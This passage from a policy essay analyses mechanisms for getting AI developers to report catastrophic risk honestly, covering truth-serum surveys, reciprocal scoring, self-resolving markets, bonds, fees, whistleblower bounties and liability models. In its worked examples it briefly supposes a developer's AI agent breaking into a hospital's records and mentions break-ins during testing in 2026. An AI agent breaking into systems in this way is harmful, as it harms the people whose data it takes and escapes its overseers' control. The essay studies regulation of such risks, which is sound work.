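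Honesty is an equilibrium here, meaning nobody expects to gain by lying if everyone else is honest. The proof assumes that respondents start with the same belief about how opinions are distributed, and that each updates it correctly using her own opinion. It also assumes a sample large enough that one person barely affects the totals. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, doubt that any real survey meets these assumptions, since people who hold the same opinion often make quite different predictions.

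They therefore tested the method on people. In their first experiment, 133 participants read 72 names and terms from fields such as philosophy and the life sciences and said which they recognised. A third of the items were invented, so nobody could truthfully claim to recognise them. Some participants competed for $25 prizes, which went to those whose truth-serum scores were in the top third. In the control group, a random third won $25. Within each group, some people also earned 10 cents for every item they claimed to recognise.

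The participants who competed on their scores claimed to recognise fewer invented items than the control group and about as many real ones, even when they could earn 10 cents an item by exaggerating. They also spent longer on the survey (7 minutes 23 seconds, compared with 6 minutes 28 seconds).

The researchers had told these participants that the scoring rewarded honesty and that an MIT professor had invented it, so the explanation may have accounted for part of the effect. But in a later experiment without any explanation, participants still claimed fewer invented items as the survey went on. The method also did better than asking people to sign an oath.

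Participants in the first experiment had little to gain by lying. Claiming all 24 invented items would have earned someone an extra $2.40, while an honest participant had roughly a one in three chance of winning $25. An AI developer would have much more to gain by lying.

John, Loewenstein and Prelec (2012), in *Measuring the prevalence of questionable research practices with incentives for truth telling*, asked more than 2,000 psychologists about their own conduct. Incentives for honesty led more of them to admit to questionable practices, and the effect was larger for practices they found harder to defend. These respondents had something to hide, as a developer might, but they answered anonymously, which a company can't do when its answer helps to set its own fee.

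### Predicting another team's forecast

In reciprocal scoring, forecasters give a probability directly instead of choosing from a list of answers. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, divide forecasters with strong records into separate teams. Each forecaster predicts the other team's median forecast and earns more the closer she gets, so she can be paid without waiting for the event.

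An example with three forecasters shows the main weakness of rewarding agreement. Each estimates how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They can guess zero, find a figure of 100 million through a quick search, or work out a careful estimate of 500 million. If they win a prize only when all three agree, any of the three numbers is an equilibrium, including the lazy guess of zero.

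The lazy equilibria disappear if the other forecasters know that one forecaster, Anna, always does the work, believe that careful research would lead them to the same answer as hers, and find the prize worth the effort. They can then win only by matching Anna. In practice, the regulator would need forecasters whose reputations lead everyone to expect careful work from them.

A forecaster may also care about being right for its own sake. If α is the weight she puts on the truth and π is the weight she puts on the prize, her best forecast is

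(α × her estimate of the truth + π × the forecast she expects from others) / (α + π).

If she thinks other people's information is unbiased, she expects their estimate to match her own, so she reports what she believes. But if she puts a risk at 1%, expects the other team to say 0.5%, and cares three times as much about the prize as about the truth, she reports about 0.63%.

Private information causes a similar problem. Karger and his co-authors suggest using large teams whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of discovering a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%, so a forecaster who knows it should use it. A 10% chance may be realistic for an obscure news article, but a developer's secret test results are much harder to find. If each person has only a 1% chance of learning about them, the chance that the whole team misses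 them is 61%, and a forecaster who knows the results scores better by ignoring them. Reciprocal scoring therefore discourages people from using the kind of information that a regulator most wants from a developer.

The first large test used questions that would soon have answers. In June 2021, 1,284 people forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, such as COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. One group competed for prizes based on accuracy, a second competed to match the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and a control group entered a random draw.

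| Group | People | Median error score (lower is better) | Median error score, full range of forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored on accuracy | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| No scoring | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |

On the main measure, the two scored groups were about equally accurate (p = 0.40) and both beat the control group. Reciprocal scoring did slightly worse when the measure included each person's estimates of unlikely highs and lows (p = 0.03). That matters here because catastrophes are unlikely outcomes. The participants were also trying to match known experts and had no stake in the answers, so the experiment provides little evidence about developers judging one another.

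### Two teams that agreed and were wrong

In August 2020, Karger and colleagues used the method on questions that nobody could settle. Two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated how many American lives each of 13 policies would save during the pandemic. The teams had no contact yet ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83.

Both teams also forecast total deaths, which can be checked. Their combined median forecast was 280,000 American deaths from COVID-19 in 2020, and the actual number was just under 379,000. For 2021 they predicted about 110,000, but almost 317,000 people had died by the end of September. Forecasters who earned money for agreeing with each other had agreed on numbers that were much too low. An accuracy prize might not have prevented this, since the pandemic surprised many people, but it would have paid them less for being wrong.

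Some forecasters also said they had misreported their beliefs. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 7 of 19 said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact beliefs, by about 15% on average. The other 12 said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The distortion was modest, but none of the 19 faced a fee.

The Forecasting Research Institute used reciprocal scoring for long-range questions in its 2022 tournament on existential risk. The AI experts and superforecasters gave very different probabilities of extinction from AI, and months of debate did little to narrow the gap. Both groups may have been honest, but a regulator who based a fee on the experts' answers would charge about eight times as much as one who used the superforecasters'. The choice of panel could therefore matter more than the choice of scoring rule.

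Karger and colleagues' plan for such tournaments suggests a partial check. Forecasters would predict both an event and the other team's forecast of it. Researchers would trust scores for predicting the other team's forecasts only if forecasters who scored well also did better on questions that can be checked. An AI regulator could use precursor events, such as break-ins, as the checkable questions. A panel that was badly wrong about break-ins would deserve less trust about catastrophes, although being right about break-ins wouldn't guarantee that its catastrophe forecasts were right.

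### Markets that settle on their own last forecast

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, adapt Robin Hanson's subsidised market so that it needs no outcome.

1. Forecasters arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier forecasts and adds her own.
2. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability, so nobody knows who will be last.
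3. The last few forecasters receive a flat fee.
4. Everyone else earns money for moving the forecast closer to the final one, and loses money for moving it further away.

If a forecaster moves the estimate from q to r and the final forecast is s, she receives

b[s ln(r/q) + (1 − s) ln((1 − r)/(1 − q))],

where b is the size of the subsidy. This is Hanson's formula with the final forecast in place of the outcome.

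A forecaster can try to mislead later forecasters, who may believe her report. To prevent this, the mechanism pays her only if enough others with independent information follow her that the final forecast depends very little on her report. Honest reporting is then an equilibrium, provided that forecasters are rational, are indifferent to risk and start from the same beliefs. Their private information must also be independent given the true answer, and each piece must be informative but not decisive.

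The mechanism may need many forecasters. Suppose each forecaster has a private clue with a 70% chance of pointing the right way. The paper's formula guarantees that if at least 45 people follow her, the final forecast she should expect is within one percentage point of her honest estimate. For a risk of 1%, an error of one point is as large as the risk, and reducing it to a tenth of a point would take 71 people. The formula gives an upper limit, so fewer people might be enough. But it would be hard to find even 20 people with independent knowledge of a developer's secret model, since most outside experts read the same few reports.

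The rewards are also small when the risk is small. With a subsidy of $1 million, a forecaster who moves the estimate from 0.5% to 1% earns about $1,900 if the final forecast is 1%, and loses about $1,500 if it is 0.5%. The regulator would do better to ask how likely a payable incident is to become an unpayable catastrophe, which the invented developer puts at 20%. A forecaster who correctly moved that estimate from 10% to 20% would earn about $44,000, enough to pay for some research.

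Nobody seems to have tested this design properly, and Srinivasan and colleagues call such tests the most important next step. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of the field, is sceptical and describes such a market as a bubble, because nothing outside the market gives the contracts a value. It also discusses a market on whether scientific findings would replicate, which the organisers settled at its final prices because the replications were taking too long. The market predicted 75% of the outcomes correctly. But the traders had expected the organisers to settle it on real results, so this isn't evidence that they would have been as accurate without that expectation.

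The comparison with a bubble seems partly fair. The proof shows that honest forecasters have no reason to start lying, but not that traders would be honest in the first place.

### Trout's fee on training runs

Trout is the only author discussed here who has built a detailed AI scheme around one of these methods. His AI Disaster Insurance Program would cover every developer that trains a model with more than a set amount of computing power. The government would take over liability for uninsurable disasters and charge developers a fee for each training run. For a catastrophe that would leave nobody to compensate, the fee would function as a tax on risk.

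1. A government agency estimates how much harm each kind of disaster would do.
2. Every year or so, it asks a panel how likely each disaster is for a model trained with a given amount of computing power, and pays the panel by the Bayesian Truth Serum.
3. The panel includes the developers, but most members are independent experts. Any developer that wants to train a frontier model must have answered the latest survey.
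4. The agency multiplies the probability by the harm to set the fee, and may leave out a developer's own answer when calculating that developer's fee.
5. Developers that collude pay heavy fines, and whistle-blowers receive modest rewards.
6. The fees help to pay for safety research.

The last step uses a formula called quadratic financing, which adds more public money to projects that several developers support. If five developers each give $1 million to a project, the government adds $20 million, but it adds nothing if one developer gives the whole $5 million. Trout chose this formula because safety research benefits every developer, so each would otherwise prefer to let the others pay.

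Unlike an inspection, the survey lets a developer reveal how dangerous it thinks its model is without handing over technical secrets. It would probably also cost less.

The programme seems to have made little progress since 2024. Trout looked for a mechanism design specialist to help develop it and hoped to run an experiment, but no results seem to have appeared. No government appears to have tried the programme, and his later proposals rely on compulsory insurance instead.

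### What the survey reward has to beat

Suppose the government values a catastrophe whose damages could not be paid at $1 trillion, so each percentage point of risk adds $10 billion to the fee. The average answer in the hypothetical survey was 1.15%, which makes the fee $11.5 billion. The developer is one of the 35 respondents who believe the risk is 1%. The survey pays $10,000 for each point of score.

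The developer expects an honest answer to score 0.26 and an answer of 0.1% to score −0.12, so lying would cost it about $3,800. But the lie would also lower the average answer by 0.009 percentage points, saving it $90 million.

Trout suggests that the government could overcome this by greatly increasing the survey reward. In this case, it would have to pay more than $230 million per point. At that rate, an independent expert who sincerely answered 0.1% would lose about $27 million on her information score, so no sensible expert would join the panel.

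Basing the fee on the median isn't a reliable fix. A median usually reduces a single respondent's influence, but in this survey 50 experts chose 0.1% and 50 chose something higher. By switching to 0.1%, the developer would lower the median from 0.55% to 0.1% and cut its fee by $4.5 billion.

Leaving out the developer's own answer works better, since nothing it says about itself can then affect its fee. But its answers can still affect its rivals' fees. If it reported a rival's risk as 5% when it believed the risk was 1%, it could raise that rival's fee by about $400 million and lose about $3,600 in survey rewards.

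Trout sees some benefit in this rivalry, because developers that agreed to report low numbers would each be tempted to break the agreement and raise their competitors' fees. But if all five developers overstated one another's risk, each would pay about $1.6 billion too much, and the regulator's estimates would be too high instead of too low. The regulator could ignore everything developers say about their own and one another's risk, but then it would lose the private information it surveyed them to get.

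Asking employees might be a better way to get that information. An employee who owns a hundred-thousandth of the company would bear only about $900 of a $90 million increase in its fee, less than the $3,800 she could expect to lose by lying. The regulator would have to keep her answer anonymous, as John and her co-authors did with the psychologists. Few people may know enough about a secret model to give a useful answer, and an employee who owned much more of the company would have the same reason to lie as her employer.

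Developers could also try to influence the independent experts. Each expert who answers 0.1% instead of 1% saves the developer $90 million. Fines might deter bribery, but a developer could legally give research grants to experts who already think its models are safe, and hope the regulator puts them on the panel.

### Agreeing on the wrong number

Even if nobody has a stake in the fee, honesty isn't the only equilibrium. Suppose all the experts choose among three answers at random and predict that a third of respondents will choose each one. In a large survey, every answer then scores about zero, so nobody gains by being the first to answer honestly.

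A shared habit of understating risk would be harder to notice. If everyone reported a tenth of their real estimate and predicted that everyone else would do the same, they would earn the same truth-serum scores as if they had all been honest, because the scores depend on how many people choose each answer and not on what the answers mean. Trout's independent majority is a reasonable defence, because experts who pay no fee have little reason to adopt such a habit.

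Self-resolving markets discourage one version of the problem, in which every forecaster repeats the opening estimate. Nobody earns anything in that case, so forecasters as a group would do better by sharing what they know. But earning nothing does little to deter a developer that likes the opening estimate.

None of these methods can correct a mistake that everyone shares. Experts who all relied on the same flawed safety report could answer honestly and all be wrong, and so could an insurer who relied on it. Asking more experts who relied on that report would help very little. The regulator would learn more from a few people with different evidence, such as testers it had hired itself.

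Repeating the survey can also weaken the incentive for honesty, because respondents can use last year's results. The truth serum works only if respondents predict one another's answers from their own opinions, so Trout would stop participants from running private surveys of experts shortly before the official one. But last year's official survey is just as useful to them. If everyone predicts the same 50%, 35% and 15% as last year and opinions haven't changed, every answer scores zero, so answering honestly doesn't raise anyone's score. Under reciprocal scoring, respondents could copy last year's median even more easily.

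The regulator could recruit new experts each year and keep the breakdown of their answers secret. The average would be much harder to hide, because developers have to know what they owe. Anyone who sees a fee of $11.5 billion for a $1 trillion catastrophe can work out that the panel's average answer was 1.15%.

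## Combining the instruments into one scheme

An expert panel can estimate the risk of a catastrophe that would make payment impossible, but a regulator needs other instruments for events after which payment is still possible. When several instruments apply to one company, their incentives can cancel out, so the combined scheme can reward a false report even if each instrument rewards honesty on its own.

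### The invented developer's year

On 1 January the invented developer files three reports. The regulator uses a penalty weight of $10 billion for the two that can settle.

| Outcome | Report | Instruments | Due at filing | Due if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precursor event (a break-in) | 20% | Quadratic score, collected as a fee and a later penalty | $200 million | $6 billion |
| Payable incident | 5% | Fee and liability (logarithmic), with insurance for victims' compensation | $450 million fee and $50 million premium | $30 billion |
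| Unpayable catastrophe | 1%, with reasons | Safety rules and an independent panel | Nothing | Nothing that anyone could collect |

Both fees include a discount of $10 million for each percentage point of risk the developer declares, which cancels what the developer gains by declaring a lower risk. The premium buys $500 million of cover at a loading of 100%.

The developer also posts a $50 billion bond with an independent trustee. The bond covers the largest possible break-in penalty, $10 billion, plus the $40 billion that a developer must have at stake before it will honestly report a 5% risk. If capital costs the developer one percentage point more than the bond earns, the bond costs it $500 million a year. The bond is the same size whatever risk the developer reports, so the developer can't reduce this cost by changing its report.

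Suppose the developer instead reported zero for the break-in and 0.1%, the lowest permitted figure, for the incident. It would expect to be about $410 million a year worse off than with honest reports, even if it had nothing to lose beyond the bond. If a developer privately believed the incident had a 1% chance of happening, the bond would have to be about $16 billion larger to keep it honest. The honest developer would pay an average of about $3.3 billion a year in fees and penalties, which the regulator can return as a fixed refund.

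The 1% report carries no fee, because the developer could reduce any fee by reporting a lower number. The regulator asks the panel how likely it is that an incident whose damages the developer could pay will become a catastrophe whose damages it couldn't, and relies on safety rules to reduce the danger.

Suppose that in May one of the developer's agents breaks into a hospital's records. The hospital confirms it, and an independent adjudicator rules that the event counts. The trustee releases $6 billion, and the developer has a month to refill the bond. The break-in also triggers an inspection, regardless of what the developer reported in January. The regulator adds the result to the developer's record.

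If the break-in grows into a payable incident, the trustee releases another $30 billion. This money can go to the victims and count towards the damages the developer owes. If the damages are $20 billion, the developer still pays the full $30 billion. It would have owed $46 billion if it had declared 1%. Crediting the penalty against damages weakens the incentive only if the damages exceed the penalty.

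### How the instruments interfere

If a report can also trigger a pause, the developer has a reason to lie that no practical fee can outweigh. Suppose the law pauses any developer that declares a payable-incident risk of 4% or more, and a pause costs the hypothetical developer $2 billion, roughly three weeks of Anthropic's sales in early 2026. If the developer's honest estimate is 5%, declaring 3.9% adds about $14 million to its expected fees and liability. The penalty weight would have to be about $1.4 trillion to outweigh the cost of the pause.

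Abaluck avoids this by basing the pause on the forecasts of AI evaluators. He leaves the threshold for later work, though he says an extinction risk above 10% within a year would demand immediate action. He would also have the evaluators use public market prices, which would give a developer facing a pause a $2 billion incentive to push those prices down.

If a break-in triggers the pause, rather than a report, the developer has more reason to hide the break-in. Hiding it would save the developer the $6 billion penalty and the $2 billion cost of the pause, or $8 billion in total. If only one in ten hidden break-ins is discovered, the extra penalty for concealment has to exceed $72 billion to deter this, which is more than the whole bond.

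A tax on catastrophic risk can also discourage honest reporting. Suppose the government values the unpayable catastrophe at $1 trillion and multiplies this by the developer's declared incident risk of 5% and the panel's 20%. Each point of declared risk would then cost the developer another $2 billion, on top of a fee of about $100 million. The developer would do best to declare about 0.24%, even if it could pay every penalty in full. The government should therefore get both probabilities from people who don't pay the tax.

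Insurance that reimburses the understatement penalty cancels it, because the developer then bases its declaration on the insurer's price. A ban on such policies also has to cover other promises with the same effect, such as an agreement by an investor or a large customer to repay the developer after an incident. The law should make all these promises unenforceable. A surety is acceptable because it recovers what it pays from the developer.

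The developer could get the same protection by trading. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if the break-in happens trades at 12 cents on a prediction market, while the developer believes the risk is 20%. To report a risk above 12%, the developer would have to pay the regulator more than 12 cents for each extra dollar of relief from the penalty, when it could buy the same protection on the market for 12 cents. If it could trade as much as it liked at that price, it would do best to report 12%. It would also lose little from a break-in, so it would have less reason to prevent one.

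Prediction markets are currently too small for this. In a market with a $1 million subsidy, a trader who pushed the price from 20% to 99% would win only about $1.6 million. But a bank could sell the developer a private contract worth billions, so a ban on trading has to cover private contracts too.

The developer could also copy a published price. Reporting the market's 12% instead of its own 20% would add only $64 million to its expected penalty, and it might accept that to avoid an investigation into why its report differed from the market. Traders could also copy the developer's report. The regulator should therefore collect the report before the contract opens and publish it after the contract closes. Keeping the report secret until then may be hard for a listed company, because investors could work it out from the company's fee.

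### Ways around the scheme

A developer gains little by moving abroad if the rules apply to every developer that sells in the country. deVadoss would enforce declarations through app stores, cloud platforms, payment systems and insurers, which a company can't easily avoid while it has customers there. But a model used only inside the company never reaches an app store, and the break-ins of 2026 happened during testing. Cloud platforms could still check such a model, unless the developer ran it in its own data centres abroad. deVadoss also leaves open who would supervise the platforms, which matters because Google and Amazon both run large clouds and own shares in Anthropic.

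Splitting the firm doesn't by itself reduce what it owes. Suppose the developer divides into five companies, each with a 1% chance of causing the incident. Their fees total the same as before, but the company that has the incident owes $46 billion instead of $30 billion. If they could all pay, the split would cost them an average of about $800 million more a year. Splitting saves money only if the new companies can't pay their penalties or are too small for the rules to cover. The regulator should therefore apply its size limits and bond requirements to all companies under common control.

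Delaying a filing is more profitable. A regulator might let a developer raise its declaration after a break-in by paying the difference in fees, as it would for a danger the developer had discovered itself. But suppose every payable incident starts with a break-in. The developer could then declare 0.1% in January and raise this to 25% only after a break-in. In the 80% of years without one, it would never pay the higher fee. This would save it about $390 million a year on average, compared with declaring 5% in January and making the same correction.

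After a break-in, the January declaration should therefore stand, and the regulator should score a new forecast separately. Any right to correct a declaration creates the same problem if warnings usually come before the harm. A developer that misses the January deadline should pay the fee for a high declared risk and face the liability for a low declared risk.

A developer can also keep its private estimate out of writing. If executives discuss the risk only in conversation, a court has no record to compare with the report. The fee and penalty still work, because they depend on the number the developer files and on what happens afterwards. This is an advantage over punishing insincere reports by law, which would require proof of what the company believed.

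Written estimates would still help inspectors. Abaluck suggests that developers run internal prediction markets and give employees money they must use to trade. The prices would provide a dated record of what staff believed. Managers who feared this record would avoid awkward questions, so the regulator should choose the questions.

### Rewards for whistleblowers and bounty hunters

Rewards for insiders could make discovery more likely, and so reduce the penalty needed to deter concealment. When a person's tip leads to sanctions above $1 million, the US Securities and Exchange Commission pays that person 10% to 30% of the money. At those rates, an employee who exposed a hidden break-in would get at least $600 million of the $6 billion penalty.

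Such a large reward could tempt someone to invent an accusation. If a fabricated claim had a 1% chance of succeeding, it would be worth $6 million on average. Few employees could pay a fine large enough to offset that gain. Capping the reward at $10 million would reduce the average gain to $100,000, which a fine and the threat of prison could outweigh.

*Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud* (Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo, 2017) models this trade-off. Rewards too small to make up for retaliation produce no reports, while larger ones need tougher sanctions for lying. Nobody comes forward if courts demand too much proof, but if they demand too little, employees accuse innocent and guilty companies alike, so a company gains nothing by behaving well. In the model, only making courts more accurate helps in every respect.

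This suggests paying for evidence of hidden events rather than for claims that a developer misreported its beliefs. Logs can show whether a break-in happened. A court would find it much harder to decide whether executives who reported a 5% risk believed it was 20%, and both true and false accusers could exploit the court's mistakes. VoxEU reports that false claims have not been a major problem in the United States, but that experience comes largely from fraud, which tends to leave financial records.

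In June 2024, more than a dozen current and former employees of leading AI companies said that confidentiality agreements and fear of retaliation had kept them from raising safety concerns, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect people who disclose a substantial and specific danger, even if nobody has broken the law. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) support the bill in a paper of the same name, but find gaps. The bill covers employees and independent contractors, but not the staff of outside organisations that test a developer's models. It also doesn't cover reports that a company broke a state law, such as California's SB 53.

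A bounty system also rewards outsiders who look for violations, and pays them out of the fines. Extinction Bounties' *The Catches* illustrates its main weakness with a bounty hunter who finds a laboratory secretly training a dangerous model. The hunter could claim $10 million of a $50 million fine, but the laboratory offers $15 million for silence. The invented developer has $6 billion at stake, so it could afford to offer far more, while the reward is capped at $10 million. The cap discourages false accusations, but it also reduces the bribe needed to keep a bounty hunter quiet.

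One way to counter hush money is to let anyone who accepts it keep it and still claim the reward, so the developer can't rely on their silence. Another is to pay only the first person to report. Buccirossi and colleagues cite earlier work showing that rewarding the first member of a criminal group to confess deters crime by making the members distrust one another. The reward in that work is paid from the other members' fines.

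They also advise against requiring people to report internally first, since guilty managers could pay them to go no further. Dropping that requirement would probably change little for honest companies. *Call on AI Companies* notes that three-quarters of recipients of Securities and Exchange Commission awards had first tried to raise the matter internally.

Developers also run their own bounties. OpenAI launched one in March for abuse and safety risks in its products (OpenAI, 2026). It may uncover flaws, but it is a poor check on the company's reports because the company decides which findings qualify.

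### When two instruments beat one

A regulator could try to avoid this interference by using a single instrument, but *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) shows when that would be a mistake. In the model, each company knows how much harm it could do, but the regulator knows only how harm varies across companies, so it has to set one safety standard for all of them. Liability lets each company match its precautions to the harm it could do. But companies take too little care if they couldn't pay for all of that harm or if victims might not sue.

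In his numerical example, companies could cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. A regulator that relied only on a standard would require each company to spend $86.12 on precautions.

| Company's assets | Chance that victims sue | Better instrument if used alone | Best standard alongside liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 |
| $60,000 | 50% | Standard | $86.12, with no benefit from liability |

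In the first two rows, using both instruments works better than using either alone. The standard can be lower because liability already makes the more dangerous companies spend more than the standard requires. A $70 standard affects only companies that could do less than about $13,000 of harm. In the last row, liability is too weak to make any company exceed the standard. If companies could always pay and victims always sued, liability alone would be best.

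Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, reach a similar result for companies that can pay in full but don't know how much care a court will demand. Companies that are very unsure may take too little care. Companies that are only slightly unsure may take too much, because a small extra precaution greatly reduces their chance of losing in court. A minimum standard makes companies more careful, so it helps only when they would otherwise take too little care. It should be lower than the ideal level of care, because liability makes companies more careful too. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) found that the argument needs one more assumption, which they consider mild.

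These models concern precautions, not honest reporting, but they suggest how to treat each of the invented developer's outcomes. A payable incident calls for both liability and safety rules, because courts have little experience with such cases and the damage could exceed the developer's assets. An unpayable catastrophe leaves nobody to sue, so only safety rules can help. Liability may be enough for smaller harms that victims notice and developers can easily pay for.

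A regulator can safely vary Shavell's single standard between developers only according to things it can observe for itself, such as the computing power used to train a model. If it used developers' reports to set a stricter standard for those that declare a high risk, developers would have another reason to declare a low risk, because stricter rules cost them money.

### A checklist for any proposal

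Five questions expose most of the weaknesses in a scheme for honest risk reporting.

1. **What resolves?** The proposal should name a deadline, a rule for settling doubtful cases, and an event after which someone can still pay and be paid.
2. **Who decides?** Someone has to rule on the event, choose the experts and set the restrictions. Check whether the developer pays these people, supplies all their evidence or can influence the price they rely on.
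3. **What does a lie earn?** Add up every benefit of a lower number, including cheaper insurance, lower taxes, a smaller award in court and a pause avoided.
4. **What does a lie cost?** Multiply the extra penalty by the chance that the developer will have to pay it, then subtract anything it can recover through insurance, trading or a refund linked to its report. Check small lies as well as large ones, and check whether it could do better by filing late or hiding the event.
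5. **Who can pay?** Count only money that will still exist after the event and that other creditors can't take first.
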